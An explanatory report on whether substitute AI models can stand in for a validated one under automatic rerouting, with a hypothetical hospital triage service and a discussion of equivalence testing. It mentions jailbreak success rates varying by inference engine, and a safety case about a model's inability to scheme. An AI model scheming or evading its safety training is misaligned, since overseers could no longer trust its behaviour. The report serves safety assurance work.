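# Whether a Substitute AI Model Can Stand In for the Validated One When Requests Are Rerouted Automatically

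## How automatic rerouting replaces a validated model

Automatic rerouting sends a request to a different AI model from the one the caller asked for, without a person making that decision at the time. Businesses that build services on large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, do this to stay online when a model fails or to save money. Model developers also do it to keep some requests away from their most capable systems.

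An organisation that tests an AI service before putting it to use tests it with one particular model. When a request is rerouted to another model, the test results may no longer describe what the user receives, and the organisation may have no results for the other model.

### What the tests cover

What a customer calls a model has several parts, and a change to any of them can change the answers. The weights are the billions of numbers set during training, which developers release in numbered or dated versions. The configuration includes a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's words, and settings such as the maximum length of an answer or the amount of reasoning the model does first. It also includes safeguards such as classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and answers for restricted topics. Finally, a host runs the model on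 particular machines with particular software.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights, shows how much configuration can matter. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 and gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. Mythos 5 runs with some safeguards lifted, whereas classifiers on Fable 5 divert cybersecurity requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A test of Mythos 5 on security work is therefore poor evidence of what a Fable 5 customer will get.

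Validating a model for a use means gathering evidence that it does a stated job well enough with the inputs, people and procedures involved in that use. A high score on a general benchmark is not sufficient. The validated model is the exact model and configuration that the evidence covers, and a substitute is any other model that answers a request in its place. Organisations in safety-critical fields often present their evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument, supported by test results or analysis, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For an AI service, this argument also assumes that the model in service is the one they tested, though the assumption may not be stated.

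In an invented example, a hospital service sorts 10,000 patient messages a month, of which 3%, or 300, are urgent. The model labels each message urgent or routine and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. If it labels a message routine with a confidence of at least 0.9, the service files the message without a nurse reading it. Nurses read everything else. The dangerous error is labelling an urgent message routine with high confidence, because no nurse will see it. Before launch, the hospital ran the validated model on old messages that nurses had already sorted, counted these errors and used the count to set the cut-off at 0.9. The cut-off is therefore based on that model's errors, and a substitute can be wrong more often at the same reported confidence.

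### Why a request goes to another model

The most familiar trigger is an outage. A provider's machines fail, or demand grows so high that the provider enforces a rate limit, which caps the number of requests a customer may send in a given time. Rerouting for this reason is called failover. It affects whatever requests arrive during the outage, so the substitute receives roughly the same mix as the validated model would have. The hospital gets about 14 messages an hour, so a two-hour outage would send about 28 to the substitute, and perhaps one of those would be urgent.

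Businesses also reroute to save money. A small program called a router estimates how hard each request is and passes the ones it rates as easy to a cheaper model. The substitute therefore receives a selected sample of requests, which may include hard ones that the router misjudged. For example, a short message about feeling tired since starting new tablets looks easy but may not be. The hospital's tests covered the two models together only if the router was already in place when the hospital ran them.

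In safeguard fallback, a safety filter blocks the validated model from answering and another model answers instead. Whether this happens depends on the topic of the request. It may happen daily in a service whose field is close to the restricted subjects, but not once in a year in a service whose users never ask about them.

Developers also retire old models on a schedule, usually with notice, but a withdrawal can come overnight. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes one such case. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic stated that the US government had directed it to suspend foreign nationals' access to the two models, so it disabled both for all customers. Opus 4.8 stayed available. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on July 1, nineteen days later. If the hospital had depended on Fable 5 and rerouted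 messages throughout the outage, about 6,300 would have gone to a substitute, including about 190 urgent ones.

The Fable 5 service that returned in July also differed from the earlier one. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Anthropic's agreement with the government added guardrails that route some cybersecurity queries to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026), from the risk-intelligence firm RANE, reported that some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, would also fall back to Opus 4.8. A software company that had validated Fable 5 in early June would have found Opus 4.8 handling some of its requests in July under the same product name.

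Finally, a host can change what it serves without changing the model's name. It may store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, point the name at a newer version, or rewrite the system prompt. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, recalls a wave of complaints earlier that year from developers who said that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had become worse after the company quietly changed it. The request is not rerouted in these cases, but the effect on the assurance case is the same, because the configuration that answers is not the one that produced the evidence.

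### Failover to the same model on another host

A company can keep the substitute close to the validated model by switching to the same model at a second provider when the first fails. It usually does this in a gateway, software that all its requests to AI models pass through.

GitLab, which runs a platform for software development, reroutes requests by hand. Its *AI Gateway* runbook, a set of instructions for engineers during an incident, says that changing the list of default models normally takes 30 to 60 minutes because the list is part of the deployed software. In an emergency, an engineer can override the list through a stored setting and re-run the latest deployment, which takes about two to five minutes. The runbook's example keeps Claude Sonnet 4.6 for chat and code generation but moves it from Google's Vertex AI to Amazon's Bedrock. The engineer files a change request, which leaves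 a record of the switch. The runbook warns that re-running an older deployment by mistake will bring back old software and may undo security fixes.

Salesforce, a maker of business software, reroutes requests automatically in Agentforce, its product for building AI agents. Salesforce's *When LLMs Go Down, Ensure Your Agents Stay Up* describes two modes, both of which move requests from OpenAI's own servers to the same model on Microsoft's Azure. In "soft failover", the gateway retries a single request on Azure after certain error codes. The "circuit breaker" sends all requests to Azure if at least 40% of the traffic to OpenAI fails within 60 seconds, and switches back after 20 minutes if OpenAI has recovered. Separately, when a call takes too long, the gateway starts a second one in parallel and uses whichever answer arrives first. Customers can see these interactions in their audit logs.

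A service can differ between platforms even when the model's weights are identical. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* notes that the company updated its biology classifier on August 6, 2026 on its own platforms, with Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry "to follow". Until they did, a customer who failed over from Anthropic to Bedrock kept the same model but got an older filter. This is a far smaller change than a switch of model, and a short comparison on the hospital's own test messages would probably show whether it matters. Salesforce's failover may not stay this limited, because the company plans to extend it to other providers, including Anthropic and Google's Gemini, and eventually to let customers choose fallback models and vendors.

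### One request through Anthropic's fallback

In safeguard fallback, the substitute is deliberately a different model, and generally a less capable one. Anthropic tuned its classifiers cautiously when it launched Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic's announcement, said that they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. This average is a poor guide to the rate for any particular service. Many businesses will stay far below it, but so many requests in professional biology research fall back that Anthropic advises against using Fable models for that work at all.

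Suppose the hospital's validated model is Fable 5, and a parent writes in because a child has swallowed rat poison. The biology classifier is meant to catch dual-use work, which could serve both medicine and weapons, and its topics include toxicology. It should let the parent's message through, but suppose it doesn't. What happens next depends on how the hospital's programmers have set up the application programming interface (API), the channel through which their software sends requests to Claude.

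If they have done nothing, the hospital gets no label for the message. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, its documentation for programmers, explains that a blocked request returns as a normal response, with the code 200, which web servers use for success, and "refusal" as the reason for stopping. A monitoring system that looks for error codes will therefore raise no alarm. Anthropic advises customers to count refusals and substitute answers separately and to set an alert on the gap between the two.

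If the programmers have switched fallback on, the API re-runs the same request on a substitute and returns a single response. They can let Anthropic choose the substitute through a "default" setting, or list up to three models from a permitted set, which the API tries in order. Anthropic suggests the list for customers who want control over the substitute, such as by "pinning a model your application has qualified". The choice matters for anyone with an assurance case because, under the default, Anthropic can change the substitute as its recommendations change, without any action by the customer. Blocked biology requests went to Opus 4.8 in June 2026, but by November they went to Opus 5. A hospital that used the default and had tested Opus 4.8 as its substitute would have had to test again, but it might not have noticed the change.

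The parent then writes a second message in the same conversation. The API keeps a record of which model answered for about an hour, and it sends the new turn straight to that model without trying Fable 5 first. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. It is used because the text that set off the classifier is still part of the conversation and would probably set it off again. One flagged sentence can therefore move a whole exchange to the substitute, including later questions that no classifier would have stopped. Anthropic does not guarantee sticky routing, so the requested model may come back at any turn.

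A classifier can also interrupt an answer partway through. If the customer's software uses streaming, receiving the answer piece by piece as the model writes it, the substitute continues from the partial text, and the user reads one answer written by two models. Without streaming, the API discards the partial text and the substitute starts over. A change of model mid-answer hardly matters for a one-word label, but it may matter for a long report or program code, because the substitute receives the visible text of the unfinished answer but not the reasoning that led to it.

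This kind of fallback does not cover outages. If Fable 5 is overloaded, the API returns the error, and the customer must arrange failover separately. If the substitute is overloaded, the API returns the original refusal. A hospital that wants protection against both refusals and outages may therefore end up with two different substitutes for the validated model, each receiving a different selection of messages.

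*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, June 2026) warns that each API call must carry its own fallback setting. Retry buttons and follow-up calls often build their requests in separate code, which can leave the setting out. When several AI agents work on one job, only the agent whose request the classifier blocked moves to the substitute, and the others stay on Fable 5.

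### Which model answers, and who can tell

Anthropic chooses the substitute based on the topic and the requested model. The table shows how this worked in its apps in November 2026, according to the help pages for Fable and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. "Frontier LLM development" means work on building the most advanced language models, such as work on the systems that spread training over many machines.

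| Requested model | Offensive cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | Frontier LLM development | Attempts to extract the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked, no substitute |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked, no substitute |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No switch | No switch | Blocked, no substitute |

A conversation can be rerouted more than once. If a biology question moves it from Fable 5 to Opus 5, it stays on Opus 5, and a later question about exploiting a software flaw can move it to Opus 4.8. Lists of permitted substitutes also go out of date quickly. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Fallback credit* listed two for Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, still lists only Opus 4.8 in *Fallbacks*, part of the manual for its testing software, Inspect.

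The Claude apps switch models by default, while the API does so only if a programmer enables it. When an app switches, it notifies the user and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The app then stays on the substitute for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. If the user has turned switching off, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can edit the message or manually send it to another model. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an attached document can cause a switch.

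A programmer who does ask for it can check three places. The response includes the name of the model that produced the answer. A marker called a fallback block shows where one model's output ends and the next one's begins. A field called `usage.iterations` lists every attempt. In a sample response in Anthropic's documentation, this field lists Fable 5 with no output and Opus 4.8 with 264 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

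Only `usage.iterations` reliably shows which model answered in every case. When sticky routing sends a turn directly to the substitute, there is no fallback block because no model declined that turn. When a classifier interrupts a streamed answer, the stream's opening event has already listed Fable 5 as the model, so software that records only this event will attribute to Fable 5 an answer that Opus finished. Bricken and colleagues caution that statistics grouped by requested model will be wrong whenever a fallback occurs.

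Such records matter for the original tests as well as for later monitoring. In Inspect, a blocked test question typically scores zero if there is no fallback, which UK AISI points out looks the same as a real failure. With fallback, the question gets the substitute's score, so Inspect stores both the model requested and the model that answered each question. If a hospital validated "Fable 5" with switching on and did not record which model answered, its evidence is about a mixture of two models in unknown proportions. Anthropic's own benchmark scores for Fable 5 include answers from Opus 4.8, according to the system card.

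### OpenAI's rerouting, for one request or a whole account

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, adopted safeguard fallback some months before Anthropic launched Fable 5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published in February, describes GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as the first that the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its internal risk rules. OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Its safeguards included classifiers that send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model less capable in cybersecurity, as OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains.

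The rerouting applied to single requests and to whole accounts. When a classifier detected signs of suspicious activity in a request, GPT-5.2 answered it instead. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a programmer's guide to the tool, describes how repeated flags could lead to all of an account's requests being rerouted to GPT-5.2 until the user obtained clearance under OpenAI's Trusted Access programme or the measure expired. Vaughan also points to dozens of reports from developers whose legitimate work had triggered the classifier.

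Under account-level rerouting, a request can go to a substitute model because of other requests from the same account. If a security team and an unrelated service share an account, the team's work can cause the service to be rerouted even when nothing in the service's own requests warrants it. OpenAI wrote that it planned to move to request-level checks in most cases. Users could see in the API logs which model had responded. On-screen notices appeared first in a test version of the command-line tool and were due in other clients some days later, so for a time some users had to read the logs to learn of a switch.

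OpenAI described a different arrangement for GPT-5.6 in June 2026. According to its help page, a suspicious request now waits while an automated system runs an additional check. If the answer passes, the user receives it from the model originally asked; otherwise, the user sees a message that the content cannot be shown. During the wait, the user may be offered a retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model, but OpenAI states that Codex will not silently switch models as part of this check. Account-level restrictions remain but are milder. After many flagged requests, the extra check can apply to everything the account sends to the two stronger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, whatever the subject. A validated service may therefore face delays or missing answers, but the evidence about the model's answers remains relevant. For the later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced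 stronger training to refuse harmful requests, monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity, and restricted access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions.

### The undisclosed safeguard of June 2026

All these systems leave some trace of which model answered. For two days in June 2026, Anthropic ran a safeguard on Fable 5 that left no such trace. Accounts disagree on whether the safeguard switched models, partly because Anthropic later revised the document that described it.

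The original 319-page system card of June 9 described the safeguard for requests about building frontier language models in a paragraph that Willison (2026) quotes at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Users would not see the safeguard at work and, according to the card, "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model." Anthropic would instead make Fable 5 itself less effective by changing the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction), or using parameter-efficient fine-tuning (training a small number of weights to adjust the model's behaviour). Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

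Researchers and developers objected within hours. According to Goldman, they complained that a user could receive a deliberately weakened answer and never learn of it. A builder of open models, writing in Interconnects' commentary *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, accepted the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology as legitimate if frustrating, but asked why Anthropic had not simply used a similar classifier here.

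Anthropic reversed the policy and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes the company's explanation. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it for weaknesses, so it has to be robust. A hidden one can be narrower and catches fewer harmless requests. Anthropic had chosen the hidden safeguard because it wanted to release the model quickly, and it now called that choice a mistake. From that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. The company also told Goldman that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers, which could mean more switches to the substitute model.

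The changelog that Anthropic added to the system card on June 11 settles the disagreement by showing that the description of the safeguard in section 1.5 was revised to reflect "fallback to an Opus model". A later section, which keeps some of the earlier history, describes the initial version as a modification of Claude's capabilities while it was running. So Anthropic replaced a safeguard that limited the same model with one that switches models. Anyone who reads only the revised section 1.5 may assume that the safeguard switched models from the start.

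The same section reports that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in the model. Anthropic monitored for this problem before launch out of concern for the model's welfare, and found no increase in apparent distress in the released version. But the prototypes show that this type of change can do more than slightly weaken answers. A customer's logs would not have shown the change, because no second model was involved and there was no switch to record. The customer could have discovered that the validated configuration was no longer in use only by testing the answers again on requests from the affected field.

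## What it means to call two models equivalent

Customers who suspect a hidden change in a model can rerun old requests and compare the answers, but they first have to decide what should have stayed the same. Two models can be equivalent in at least five ways, and evidence that they match in one way may be useless to a service that needs them to match in another.

### Five relations between two models

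Most language models choose each word partly at random, using probabilities they calculate, so the same request can produce different answers. The possible answers and their probabilities make up the model's output distribution.

| Relation | Meaning | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Both hosts load identical numbers from training | The answers, if the hosts run the model differently |
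| Same output distribution | For each request, every possible answer is equally likely from both models | The answer to one request on one run |
| Same average score | Both models get the same share of a test right | Which items each model gets right |
| Same answer item by item | Both models give the same answer to every test item | Stated confidence, and answers to other requests |
| Fitness for a stated use | The substitute does the job as well as the validated model, within a margin fixed in advance | Anything the use does not depend on |

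Two copies of a model with identical weights can still give different answers if they run on different inference engines, the programs that carry out a model's calculations. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models on several engines, keeping the weights, numerical precision, hardware and prompts fixed and always taking the most probable next word. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 78.5% on a set of school mathematics problems with the reference engine and 61.9% with an engine called Ollama, and the two runs disagreed on more than 360 of 1,319 answers. Hidden default settings caused much of the gap. Ollama penalised repeated words by default, and switching the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points. Smaller numerical differences remained after such settings were corrected. Changing the engine also changed the success rate of jailbreaks,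 prompts written to get round a model's safety training, by up to 8.9 points for the same model. These were fairly small models on the researchers' own machines, so the figures may not carry over to commercial hosts. But a company that reroutes requests to the same model on another host should at least compare the settings.

An identical output distribution is a much stronger condition. If two models share it for the requests a service receives, they have the same expected score on any test drawn from those requests, and they are equally fit for any use that depends only on the outputs. They can still disagree on single items. If each labels an ambiguous message urgent with probability 0.6 and not urgent otherwise, they will agree on it only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Two runs of the validated model will agree at the same rate, so it would also fail a requirement for identical answers.

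Two models with the same average score can still differ on many individual items. If each gets 95 of 100 items right and they have no failures in common, one is right and the other wrong on ten items. Such differences are common in practice. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), 145 comparisons of a model with a compressed version of itself showed identical scores, but in 128 of them the two versions got different items right.

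Two models that give the same answer on every item may still not be equivalent if the service also uses their confidence scores. Suppose both models wrongly label an urgent message as routine. The validated model gives a confidence of 0.7, so a nurse at the hospital reads the message. The substitute gives 0.95, so the service files the message unread.

A substitute can be fit for a use without meeting any of the other four relations, but fitness is undefined until someone specifies the use and the error that matters. A margin of two percentage points on missed urgent messages would allow six more misses a month, out of 300 urgent messages. The same margin on routine messages wrongly marked urgent would give nurses 194 more messages to read, out of 9,700 routine ones. The hospital might accept the extra reading but not the extra misses.

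### The argument for carrying evidence over

An organisation that reuses its evidence for a substitute relies on an argument with four premises, whether or not anyone has written it down:

1. The organisation gathered the evidence on the validated model.
2. The substitute matches the validated model on certain properties, within a stated margin.
3. The safety claim depends on those properties alone.
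4. The match holds for the requests and contexts that rerouting delivers.

If all four are true, the claim also holds for the substitute, though it may be weaker by up to the margin. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for more rigorous assurance cases, distinguishes two ways to defeat such an argument. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the claim, as when engineers have evaluated a checking tool only against a previous version of the system. Most objections to a substitute are undercutting. For example, a hospital that has never tested its substitute can no longer justify calling the service safe, even though it has no proof that the substitute is unsafe.

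**The evidence was gathered on the validated model.** This assumption is false if fallback was on during the tests and nobody recorded which model answered, or if the host has since changed the configuration under the same name. According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), an organisation can often reuse task definitions, rules for including cases, reference answers and scoring procedures after a model changes, but it needs new evidence for claims about the model's outputs if the change is material. The hospital can run the substitute on its old messages and compare the results with the nurses' decisions, which costs far less than the original study.

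**The substitute matches within a margin.** Often nobody has measured the match, and a provider's recommendation does not replace a measurement. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) compared models used as evaluators on the same 50 cases. The verdict changed in 19 cases when Llama 3.3 70B was swapped for GPT-OSS 120B, which a provider had designated as its replacement. The researchers made this comparison after the fact and called the two models slightly differently, so 38% is a rough figure, but it is still far too high for a customer to assume that a designated replacement will behave like the original.

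**The claim depends on those properties alone.** This may be the hardest premise to check, because an organisation can overlook a property that matters. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, studied a similar problem in the software that builds and tests AI systems. In their scheme, each check has a declared list of the data, code and other items it depends on, and its stored result stays valid only while the digital fingerprint of every listed item is unchanged. By default, substituting a model therefore invalidates any stored result that depends on it. An organisation can declare a looser equivalence, but only in its policy, where others can review it.

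Mukhopadhyay and Nalla prove that reusing earlier results leads to the same release decision as rerunning every check under certain conditions, one of which is that the declared items include everything that could change the result. If something is missing from the list, an outdated result passes every control. To see how often this happens, they replayed 38,083 changes in 714 public projects. Reusing results avoided 83.4% of the work, but for 3.3% of the changes, a result was reused even though its undeclared code or settings had changed. These cases occurred in 31% of the projects. Adding code dependencies that a program can trace automatically to the declared items cut the share of such changes to 0.4%.

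No program can trace in this way the properties of a language model that a safety claim depends on. The hospital might list accuracy and forget calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (Rai, Kothari and colleagues, 2025) compared three sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, whose accuracy on two classification tasks differed by less than six points. Calibration differed substantially between the sizes, and the models generally relied on different words in the input.

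Rerunning a random share of the reused checks can protect against forgotten properties. If the share is ρ, an undeclared dependency that matters in n releases goes undetected with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ, which is about 12% for a 10% share and 20 releases. A service could similarly send a random sample of ordinary requests to both models.

**Equivalence has to hold for the requests that are actually rerouted.** Suppose 200 of the hospital's 10,000 monthly messages concern poisons. The validated model labels all 200 correctly and the substitute mislabels half, but the two are equally accurate on everything else. Their overall accuracy differs by one percentage point, well within a two-point margin. If a biology classifier reroutes exactly those 200 messages, the substitute mislabels half of the messages it receives. The substitute may also have to continue another model's unfinished answer, which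 a test on complete, fresh messages does not cover.

### Tests of whether the same model is answering

Researchers have developed identity tests for customers who suspect that a provider is secretly serving a cheaper model. These tests check whether two sets of answers come from the same output distribution.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced the approach. The auditor chooses some prompts, such as 25 unfinished passages from Wikipedia, and collects about ten continuations of each from a trusted copy of the model and ten from the service. The auditor measures how similar two continuations of the same prompt are by counting the positions where both have the same token. The test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, is the average similarity within the trusted set, plus the average within the service's set, minus twice the average between the sets. If the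 distributions are identical, continuations are as similar between sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. If the similarity were 0.30 within each set but 0.22 between them, the discrepancy would be 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.44 = 0.16. To see whether chance could produce a value this large, the auditor shuffles the continuations between the sets many times and recalculates the discrepancy each time. The service fails if fewer than, say, 5% of the shuffles give a value as large.

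A test's power is its probability of detecting a real difference. Gao and colleagues measured a median power of 77.4% against versions of a model that had lower precision or a watermark, a hidden pattern that makes text traceable. Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. In summer 2024 they tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models and flagged 11, at less than a dollar per audit. However, a flag does not reliably indicate the practical effect. On a programming task, the discrepancy between services accounted for only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy differences.

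The prompts in this test are repeated and unusual, so a dishonest provider could recognise them and send them to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by sending 100 ordinary user prompts once each. For every prompt, the auditor also draws 100 answers from a trusted local copy. The auditor then ranks the service's answer among them, using a score based on how probable each token is under the local copy. If the models are the same, the ranks across all prompts are spread evenly from lowest to highest, and the auditor tests for departures from an even spread.

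Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over every rate of substitution, from no requests to all of them. The average was between 0.39 and 0.64 for 4-bit versions of three models but only 0.05 for 8-bit versions of two of them, so the test rarely detected the 8-bit substitutions. The researchers also found a false alarm in the earlier test, which flagged one host's copy of the Mistral model every time because the host left out the space at the start of each answer. With the space restored, the detection rate fell to 21%.

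Detection is harder still if the provider substitutes only some of the answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from their 8-bit versions. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the discrepancy test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, as often as it flags an unchanged model. Comparing answers directly also failed, because even with random choice switched off, answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from a local copy across 100 prompts. Cai and colleagues consider the probabilities of individual tokens a stronger signal, but many providers withhold them. Their most robust option is trusted hardware that certifies which software and weights are running. It reduced throughput by less than 3% under heavy load, but the provider has to install it.

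The most recent of these tests, *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), addresses both partial substitution and false alarms. Honest providers also change a model's outputs when they add a system prompt, penalise repetition or adjust the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. The test therefore compares a service with a range of honest configurations. It scores how improbable each answer is under a local copy of the claimed model, relative to that copy's typical answers, then finds the one temperature at which the batch's scores average about zero. This removes most of the effect of settings that shift all the answers together, whereas an answer from another model tends to stay improbable. The test counts the answers that still score more than three standard deviations above the expected value, and flags the service if there are more than honest configurations usually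 produce.

On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. With 200 requests, 10% of them answered by a substitute, power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test setting. Mei and colleagues' adapted versions of the two earlier tests detected nothing at that rate. Two results are less encouraging:

- When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of the honest configurations, the test wrongly flagged the developer's own service for the Qwen model in 26.9% of audits.
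- The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect. In one deployment, power never exceeded 7% on long answers, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them substituted.

A customer can use an identity test to check inexpensively for undisclosed changes, or to check whether a second host runs the model it claims to. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit that can also estimate the share of substituted answers and identify the likely substitute from a list of candidates. The rank test and API-TAIL need the model's weights, which customers of Claude or GPT do not have. Gao and colleagues' test can instead use earlier answers from the same service, if the customer saved some during validation.

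An identity test that uses a small sample of ordinary prompts will usually miss a rare change. Anthropic expected its hidden safeguard to affect 0.03% of traffic, so 200 typical requests would have had about a 6% chance of including an affected one. A test that finds no difference therefore doesn't prove that the service is identical, because it may have lacked the power to detect one. To support a claim of sameness, the customer needs an equivalence test, which must show that any difference is smaller than a stated margin. When a provider openly reroutes requests to a different model, the customer already knows that the models differ, and an identity test can't establish whether the substitute is good enough for the job.

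### A stronger substitute

A more capable model cannot always stand in for a weaker one, because it can make new errors even if it is more accurate on average. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge how well search results fit a query. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate overall than version 3.1, but it got wrong 5.7% of the cases that 3.1 had judged correctly. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5, this share was 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong.

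Whether negative flips matter depends on the claim. Suppose the hospital's validated model catches 270 of 300 urgent messages in a month, and a stronger substitute loses 15 of those but catches 25 of the 30 that the validated model missed. The substitute catches 280 and misses 20, so it satisfies a claim that the service misses no more than 30 a month. But suppose the hospital also had nurses read every message that mentioned chest pain, because it knew the validated model often missed those. The substitute's 15 new misses may concern other symptoms, for which no such check exists.

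Greater capability can also undermine a safety claim. Google DeepMind has published a safety case, a form of assurance case, arguing that a model lacks the abilities it would need to scheme, or covertly pursue its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that developers are working to add many of these abilities because they make products more useful. It recommends that the safety case explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. A safety case based on a model's inability to scheme does not support a more capable substitute, however well the substitute performs its task.

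### The same weights at lower precision

A host that stores each weight in fewer bits has to round it, so the weights are no longer exactly the same. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, show that the number of bits needed depends on what the host wants to preserve. They needed as few as 3.3 bits per weight, down from the usual 16, to keep benchmark scores within the original model's run-to-run variation, but five to six to keep the output distribution practically indistinguishable from the original's.

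Their criterion for the output distribution is that the two versions would choose the same next token at least 99% of the time if their random choices were paired as closely as possible. For a one-word label, this leaves up to about a 1% chance of a different answer. If each token matched independently 99% of the time, a 100-token answer would be identical only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), although different wording need not be worse. The hospital would also have to check messages with a confidence near 0.9, where a small shift could change whether a nurse reads them.

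A label such as "4-bit" does not fully describe a model. Singh compared two 4-bit versions of the same model, made by different methods. Their scores were only 0.58 points apart, but on 17.7% of the items one version was right and the other was wrong. Singh also audited 16 published claims of equivalence, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

### A chain of substitutes

Suppose the validated model catches 90% of urgent messages, its replacement catches 88%, and the next replacement catches 86%. Each replacement is within two points of the model before it, but the last is four points below the validated model, which means 12 more missed messages a month. In general, if each of n replacements stays within a margin m of its predecessor, the total difference can reach n × m. Identity tests do not prevent this, because differences too small for each test to detect can also add up.

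Drug regulators face a limited version of this problem. According to *Investigation into the interchangeability of generic formulations*, patients' total exposure to a generic drug and its peak concentration in the blood must normally be within 80–125% of the original's, allowing for statistical uncertainty. Regulators do not require comparisons between generics. In *Generics in transplantation medicine*, researchers compared three generics of a transplant drug with each other. Total exposure stayed within the 80–125% limits, but the uncertainty range for peak concentration extended beyond them in every pair, and one generic's peak was 77% of another's.

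Such drift is usually smaller than the worst case because differences often partly cancel. *Generic-reference and generic-generic bioequivalence of forty-two, randomly-selected, on-market generic products* cites an analysis of 120 studies in which about nine in ten comparisons between generics met the standard. Two generics can also be at most about two margins apart, because each is compared with the same original. If the customer compares each AI model only with its predecessor, drift across the series has no such limit.

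The customer can avoid the problem by comparing every substitute with the validated model, or with the level of performance that the safety claim requires. After the validated model has been retired, substitutes can be compared with it only if the customer has kept the test items and the model's answer and confidence for each.

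## Testing equivalence within a stated margin

A hospital that has kept its test messages can run a substitute model on them and compare its score with the validated model's. The scores will rarely match exactly, so the hospital has to decide whether the gap is small enough to accept. An ordinary significance test does not help with this decision, because it can only give evidence that a gap exists.

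### Why finding no difference is not enough

Suppose the hospital tests both models on 100 old urgent messages. The validated model catches 90 and the substitute catches 84. Of the 14 messages on which they disagree, the validated model catches ten and the substitute catches four. If neither model were better, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as ten to four would occur about 18% of the time. The difference is therefore not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

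The hospital would be wrong to conclude that the models are equivalent. The observed loss is six points, and the 90% confidence interval, a range of true differences compatible with the data, runs from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 0.1. A 12-point loss would mean 36 more missed messages a month. A smaller test would have been less likely to find a significant difference, so an organisation that treats "no significant difference" as equivalence has an incentive to test badly. An equivalence test instead requires the tester to demonstrate equivalence, as *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) explains, so too little data counts against the claim.

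### The two one-sided tests

The hospital first chooses an equivalence margin, m, the largest difference it will accept. In the standard procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), the hospital assumes that the true difference is at least m and tries to reject this in both directions. Let d be the substitute's observed catch rate minus the validated model's, and let SE be the standard error of d, which measures how far d typically is from the true difference by chance.

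1. To reject the possibility that the substitute is worse by m or more, (d + m) / SE must be greater than 1.645.
2. To reject the possibility that it is better by m or more, (d − m) / SE must be less than −1.645.

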